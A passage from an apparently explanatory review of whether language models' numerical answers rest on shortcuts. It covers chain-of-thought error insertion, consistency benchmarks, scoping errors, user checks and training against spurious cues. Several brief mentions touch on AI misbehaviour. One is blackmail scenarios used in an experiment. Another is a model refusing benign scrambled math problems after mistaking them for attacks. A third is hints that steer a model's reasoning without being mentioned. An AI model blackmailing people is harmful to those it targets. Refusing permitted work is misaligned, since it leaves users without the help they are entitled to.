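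GPT-4 recovered most often from miscopied numbers, which it could check against the earlier text, and least often when a false result appeared twice. We would expect this pattern if the model were correcting errors, but it was weaker for silent recoveries, so some of those may have another cause.

A model's hidden states can also indicate an error that its written reasoning doesn't mention. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on hidden states to tell correct reasoning from incorrect. It scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.59 for a classifier given only the text. Yet when the reasoning was wrong, the models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5. Yuan and colleagues could not use the signal to fix the errors, so it may play no part in silent corrections.

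Jia and Mu (2026) argue in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that the role of written reasoning depends on how hard the problem is. They took solutions that a model had got right, inserted one false step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. When the false step contained a wrong number or operation, Gemma 2 9B gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but in 64.5% on a harder multi-step arithmetic task. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were about 12% and 78%. A version of Qwen 7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave a wrong answer in 5.1% of cases on GSM8K.

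Jia and Mu conclude that the written reasoning is decorative on easy tasks, but their experiment shows only that the model could do without one line. The model kept writing after the false step, and those later lines may have restored the right number and led to the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) partly addresses this by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers also altered.

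Besides difficulty, the form of the misleading information also matters. On the multi-step arithmetic task, misleading statements in words caused a wrong answer in 18.6% of cases, far fewer than false calculations did.

Reasoning models recover from most errors inserted into their chain of thought. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters on 600 competition problems that all of them could solve. After a wrong step, most models nearly always reached the right answer, often after writing something like "wait". The strongest two reached it more than 99% of the time after five wrong steps.

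Some of those steps may have been correct, however. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The published example of an incorrect step is that 500 plus the number is 12 less than nine times the number, but this equation is correct, and its solution is 64. Another model wrote the errors automatically, and if many of them are actually correct steps, the robustness scores could be too high.

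Newer models are better at finding errors. When von Recum and colleagues asked models to locate the first mistake in multi-step arithmetic, GPT-4 succeeded in 44.0% of cases and OpenAI's o3 in 91.0%. If a false sum doesn't change a recent model's answer, the model is therefore more likely to have corrected the sum than a model from 2024 would be. The 2026 error-insertion experiments did not include that year's leading models.

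### Text that the model would not have written

An inserted error can also fail to affect the answer because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared inserted sentences with sentences of similar meaning that the model had written itself at the same point. In scenarios where a model could blackmail someone, inserted sentences barely changed the decision, while the model's own sentences often changed it substantially. These scenarios didn't involve calculations, so it is uncertain how large the problem is in arithmetic. A better test for arithmetic would be to sample many solutions, select those in which the model itself wrote 3 × 24 = 82, and count how often it answers 67.

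The wording of a model's reasoning can affect its answer even when the content stays the same. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased a model's partial reasoning, accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change, including introducing wrong steps. Expressions of doubt became about half as common, and most models wrote much shorter solutions. The written text thus influenced the answer partly by changing how much the model checked afterwards.

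Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, object that inserting errors changes the information available to the model. They shuffle the steps instead and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. But a shuffled solution may still contain the line with the result, which a model can copy. Bao and colleagues had also tried reordering the steps and found that models typically ignored the altered text and started a new line of reasoning.

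### Shortcuts that work through the reasoning

Written reasoning can cause a model's answer and still rely on a spurious correlation. Suppose a model reads that Tom has 5 more apples than Ann, writes 12 + 5 = 17 because of the word "more", and answers 17. If an experimenter changes the written 17 to 27, the model answers 27. If the prompt suggests another answer, the suggestion doesn't change the model's answer. This model would pass both of Bao and colleagues' tests, although it chose addition because of a spurious correlation. Their test for a direct path from the prompt to the answer keeps the reasoning fixed, so it can't detect a cue that acts through the reasoning.

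Macar and colleagues found that a hint can change a model's answer through its reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. They gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For 40 questions, they selected reasoning that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then copied its opening sentences into a prompt that had no hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) also found this effect in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*

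The same method could test how the word "more" affects the answer. An experimenter would take the opening of a solution to the misleading version of the apple problem and have the model continue from it on a version that states the same facts without that word. If the model then added the numbers, but subtracted when it wrote the whole solution itself, the word would have acted through the written reasoning.

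## What shortcuts mean for relying on a model's numbers

A model can use a shortcut and still write a plausible derivation and answer most test questions correctly. Users therefore can't tell from the written steps or a high benchmark score whether to trust a number the model gives.

### A failure rate hidden in an average

Suppose a model answers 98% of questions correctly when some cue agrees with the truth and 70% when it doesn't. If s is the share of questions where the cue agrees, then

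accuracy = 0.98 × s + 0.70 × (1 − s)

On a test where the cue agrees nine times in ten, the model scores 0.882 + 0.070 = 95.2%. If a user's questions have an agreeing cue only half the time, the same model is right 84% of the time, and its error rate is more than three times what it was on the test.

The test can also rank two models in the wrong order. A second model that is right 94% of the time regardless of the cue would score 1.2 points lower than the first on the test. But it is the better choice for anyone working with data where the cue agrees with the correct answer less than about 86% of the time.

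Real cues vary widely in how often they point to the right answer. Popularity did so in 68% of Lehmann and colleagues' country comparisons but only 24% of their element comparisons. A model with the invented accuracies above would score 89% on the countries and 77% on the elements.

Reporting results separately for the two groups of questions would expose the problem, but evaluators would have to suspect the right cue and have enough questions where it misleads. If the cue agrees with the correct answer on 90% of a 100-question test, it misleads on only ten questions. A model that solves 70% of such questions will still get at least nine of the ten right about 15% of the time.

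### Right once and right every time

An accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a model gets the same questions right each time. Suppose a tester asks two models the same 100 questions ten times each, and both get 95% of answers right. The first model always misses the same five questions, while the second has a 5% chance of missing any question on each attempt. The first gets 95 questions right all ten times, but the second does so on only about 60, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60.

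The second model is easier to fix, because taking the most common of its ten answers removes nearly all its errors. This removes none of the first model's errors, and its wrong answers look dependable. A shortcut tends to produce errors like the first model's, so getting the same number five times is weak evidence that the number is right. Asking variants of the question is a better test, as long as they change the cue.

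*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models for both kinds of consistency. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 prompts that most people find easy, grouped into families of four closely related prompts. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but they passed an average of 85.8% of the families (range 80.5% to 92.4%).

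OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), got 97.8% right on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right in only 70% (0.978¹⁶) of the families. It passed 92.4%, so its errors must cluster. A 2.2% error rate means an average of 0.35 wrong answers in every 16, and all of them fall in the 7.6% of families the model failed. In those families, it got an average of about 4.6 of the 16 answers wrong.

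Whether errors cluster affects how reliable a model is on longer tasks. Rojas (2026) warns in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks. If errors are independent, the model would fail more than half of tasks with 17 steps at 96% accuracy, or 35 steps at 98%. If errors cluster, it will usually complete even a long task when it handles every step reliably, but it may fail a short task almost every time because of one step it tends to get wrong.

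However, the 85.8% does not measure reliability in arithmetic. Errors in visual perception, such as misjudging a position in a picture or miscounting objects, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Only 12 of the 544 prompts are categorized as general arithmetic. Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong in four attempts, so the benchmark overstates how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. The models could not use web search or code. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models' scores.

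The exam doesn't identify the causes of these failures either.

### Competition problems in rearranged text

The Robust Reasoning Benchmark, which Golikov and colleagues published in April 2026, tests consistency on harder mathematics. It rewrites problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition, in 13 ways. Besides the interleaved problems described earlier, some versions put "not not" before numbers and adjectives, reverse the word order, or write the text into a grid along a zigzag path. Where the text needs decoding, the prompt explains the rule. The numbers and the answer never change, so the arithmetic is no harder.

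Averaged over the 13 versions, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 47% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6's drop of 52% came from refusals, which don't give users a wrong number to rely on. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack.

The researchers conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to standard formatting. The details suggest a narrower problem, because all the models did relatively well when the changes only substituted words, and the largest losses came when the text was broken into single characters. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the zigzag ran horizontally and 65% when it ran vertically, while Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1%. These models may have been unable to recover the text, in which case the scores are weak evidence of how well they would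 solve the problems once they had it. The researchers also counted a solution as wrong if it reached 32,000 tokens, and decoding the text uses some of those tokens.

In a second experiment, which is closer to ordinary use, the researchers put several unaltered problems into one prompt and scored only the last. All five open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem when others came before it, while the proprietary models were less affected. In the middle and late layers, the open models the researchers could inspect directed 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems while working on the last one. That doesn't prove that attention caused the decline, but whatever the cause, users of open models can avoid it by starting a new conversation for each calculation.

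### What carries over to the strongest models

These results don't imply that AI can do only simple mathematics. AI systems proved major open problems in 2026, and Kelly and colleagues mention a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in the proof checker Lean. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced problems, models scored 2% at its launch in December 2024. By the summer of 2026, Claude Fable had reached about 90%, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Each answer is a long exact number, so favouring familiar or round numbers would barely raise a model's score.

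Most of the causal tests, by contrast, used open models with 1 to 120 billion parameters. Many required the model to answer immediately, without written reasoning or tools. Their effect sizes can't be assumed to hold for the leading models, because model size and written reasoning changed the effects even among the open ones. Internal mechanisms can't be assumed to transfer either, since even Gemma4 12B and Llama 3.1 8B appear to represent numbers differently.

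It would also be wrong to infer that a model's everyday figures are reliable because it can produce a difficult proof. A program can check every line of a formal proof and reject a bad one, so the system can keep trying until it succeeds. Nobody checks most of the percentages in a summary of a sales report. The same generation of models that produced the proofs also failed some of the families in Humanity's First Exam.

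The list of things worth varying still applies, such as order, wording, irrelevant figures and the numbers themselves. The measured effects are more directly relevant to anyone who runs a small open model, perhaps to save money or keep data private, and especially to anyone who turns off reasoning to get faster answers.

### Numbers attached to the wrong thing

Unlike most word problems, questions from practice require the model to pick the right numbers from documents that contain many. *Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning* (Smink, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, studied what happens when a model makes a scoping error, which means attaching a number to the wrong year, unit, population or source. The main model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had to check numerical claims against evidence and answer financial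 questions from text and tables.

| Task | Solutions with a scoping error (%) | Of these errors, judged to contribute to a wrong answer (%) | Roughly, share of all solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 44.7 | 35.3 | 16 |
| Financial questions | 26.8 | 81.8 | 22 |

The last column is the product of the other two. Scoping errors were more common in fact-checking but did more damage in the financial questions. This is probably because a fact-check ends in a verdict, which can be right even if one of the figures behind it is wrong, whereas a financial answer is usually a number calculated from the figures.

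Human readers made these judgements from the written solutions. Nobody tested them by correcting the misplaced number and letting the model continue, so the middle column records informed opinions about causes. The thesis also doesn't establish that the model used shortcuts. A model might take the wrong year's figure because that figure comes first in the table, which would be a shortcut, or because the model misread a heading. The models were small, so the percentages don't apply to leading models.

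A calculator is only a partial remedy because it doesn't correct scoping errors. Suppose a company's revenue was £480 million in 2023, £600 million in 2024 and £660 million in 2025, and a user asks how much it grew in the last year. The answer is 60/600, or 10%. A model that starts from the 2023 figure instead will calculate 180/480, and a program given that calculation will return 37.5%, which is the growth over two years.

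Code correctly evaluates the expression the model writes, but it doesn't detect set-up errors, such as adding because of the word "more", subtracting the five small loaves or dividing by the wrong year's revenue. This fits the earlier finding that code helped phi-2, which is weak at arithmetic, but made Claude Haiku 4.5 no more robust. Code does make set-up errors easier to find, because a line such as "(660 − 480) / 480" shows which numbers the model chose, and a user can check them against the source without redoing the arithmetic.

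Smink also built an automatic detector for scoping errors that uses a second language model to check each number in a solution. The detector agreed only moderately with the human readers. Using such detectors to choose among several solutions to the same question modestly improved the answers.

### Checks a user can run

The experiments on models suggest some simple checks that need no access to a model's internals. Suppose a manager asks which branch sold more per employee: Leeds, with sales of £1,260,000 and 42 employees, or York, with £910,000 and 26. The answer is York, which sold £35,000 per employee, compared with £30,000 at Leeds. Leeds has higher sales and more employees, and it is named first in the question, so a model that relied on any of these cues would choose Leeds.

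The easiest check is to name York first and change nothing else. If the model chose Leeds before and now chooses York, its answer depends on the order. If it chooses York both times, the order didn't determine its answer for this pair, although it may still matter when two values are closer.

Changing the numbers takes more care, because the manager needs one change that should alter the answer and another that shouldn't. With 35 employees, York's figure falls to £26,000, so the answer should switch to Leeds. With 28 employees, it falls only to £32,500, so the answer should still be York. A model that always chooses the branch with the larger sales would pass the first test and fail the second. The manager should work out the expected answers in a spreadsheet before reading the model's, since a plausible derivation can make a wrong answer look right.

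Adding an irrelevant figure to the question can show how it affects the model's answer. If the manager adds that four of York's employees cycle to work, the answer should stay at £35,000. A reply of £41,364 means that the model subtracted the cyclists and divided by 22. The added fact has to be irrelevant on any reasonable reading. "Four of them joined last month" would be a poor choice, because a careful analyst might well adjust the number of employees for it.

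Finally, the manager can ask for the values before asking for the comparison. This is especially useful when the model has to recall the figures or find them in a document, because the manager can then tell whether a figure or the choice was wrong. Requesting each value in a separate conversation that doesn't mention the comparison is safer, since a model may otherwise choose first and fit the values to its choice. The manager can then compare the values in the spreadsheet, where the order of the items and how famous they are don't affect the result.

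The manager should change one thing at a time and ask each version more than once, as in the experiments, or random variation may look like an effect of the change. A failed check may reflect a calculation slip rather than a shortcut. This makes little difference to whether the manager should trust the number, but it affects the choice of remedy, since code will prevent a slip in the division but won't stop a model from wrongly subtracting cyclists.

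### How much a clean record proves

If a model passes every check, the remaining risk depends on how many checks there were. A model that fails a share p of independent questions will get through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a convenient approximation known as the rule of three:

upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n, with 95% confidence

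After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on a model's failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. The exact formula gives nearly the same result, because a model that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure only 4.9% of the time. Thirty trials without a failure give a limit of about 10%, which is too weak for most purposes. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

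Independence is hard to achieve. Asking one question 300 times gives a limit for that question alone, and 300 versions of one template are weak evidence about other templates. For the same reason, 5,000 GSM-Symbolic variants of 100 stories did not count as 5,000 separate problems.

The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the trials. If a cue suggests the right answer in 90% of a user's questions, 300 random questions will include only about 30 where it misleads. If the model makes no errors on the 300, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1% overall but about 10% on questions where the cue misleads. If the cue was helpful in all 300, the trials would give no information about questions where it misleads. Someone worried about a particular cue should therefore collect 300 questions in which it suggests the wrong answer.

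Whether an error rate of up to 1% is good enough depends on the volume and the stakes. With 5,000 invoices a month, it would allow up to 50 wrong totals a month on average. A new version of the model needs testing again, because the old trials were run on a different model.

### Training away a shortcut

Companies that adapt a model to their own work can also try to prevent shortcuts through training. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted spurious features in training data and tested arithmetic with word problems from GSM8K. They trained Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data where either 10% or 90% of the examples contained the features.

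In one version, the words "the", "number" or "in" appeared in correct solutions but not in incorrect ones. In the other, the researchers added a final step to the problems so that every correct answer lay between 1 and 5. For example, one problem about baseball cards has the answer 20, so they told the model to divide the result by 20, which gives 1. A model might learn from such data to guess a small number.

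The researchers compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate correct solutions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes a correct solution more likely relative to an incorrect one. KTO also uses both good and bad solutions. On the word problems, DPO and KTO gave higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning at both levels of contamination, and raising contamination from 10% to 90% changed accuracy little. With the restricted answers, accuracy fell modestly under DPO and KTO, and in some cases rose under supervised fine-tuning.

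Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are more robust in mathematics, but their results show only that these methods were more accurate. A robust method is one whose accuracy changes little as contamination grows, and by that standard supervised fine-tuning did at least as well on the restricted answers. The experiment also had no training runs on clean data, so it can't show how much harm the first 10% of contamination did.

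The planted words were a mild test because a solution can contain "the" and still get the arithmetic right, so a model could learn the habit without getting worse at arithmetic. Supervised fine-tuning never uses the incorrect solutions, so under that method the words could not indicate correctness. The restricted answers are a better test because a model can guess a small number instead of calculating. Counting how many wrong answers fell between 1 and 5 would show whether the models had learned to guess. On questions about documents, supervised fine-tuning generally did better than the other two methods, so the experiment gives no general reason to prefer one of them.

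Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, tried to remove the cues instead. GPT-4o-mini replaced the events in each question with symbols, and a program assigned random capital letters to them. "Husbands set the alarm" might become "A = 1". They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on the rewritten questions and tested it on questions rewritten the same way. With the events hidden, a model can't answer from what it associates with alarms and has to use the relations stated in the question.

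They tested this on two collections of yes-or-no questions, PrOntoQA for logic and CLadder for causal inference. Neither tests arithmetic word problems. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy after fine-tuning on 100 examples, when it answered without written reasoning. "Counter-intuitive" questions have the same logical form as ordinary ones but combine events in unlikely ways.

| Questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | With random letters |
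|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, ordinary | 99.75 | 89.00 |
| PrOntoQA, counter-intuitive | 61.50 | 83.75 |
| CLadder, ordinary | 67.60 | 67.21 |
| CLadder, counter-intuitive | 60.10 | 64.42 |

On PrOntoQA, the letters closed most of the gap between ordinary and counter-intuitive questions. They also lowered accuracy on the ordinary questions by almost 11 points, although Gui and Ji write that such losses stayed within 3%. With 90% of the data used for training, the loss on ordinary PrOntoQA questions shrank to less than a point, while accuracy on the counter-intuitive ones rose from 58.00% to 91.50%. On CLadder, the letters no longer helped on counter-intuitive questions when the model had that much data and wrote out its reasoning (95.67% without the letters and 94.62% with them).

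The method would need changes before it could help with word problems. Replacing Tom, Ann and the apples with letters would remove cues from the story, but "A has 5 more than B" still contains the word "more" and the number 5, so the model could still use a familiar or irrelevant number. Replacing the numbers with letters too would hide the familiar values, and a program could put them back for the calculation. The model would still have to decide from the word "more" whether to add or subtract, so its training would need enough problems in which "more" calls for subtraction.
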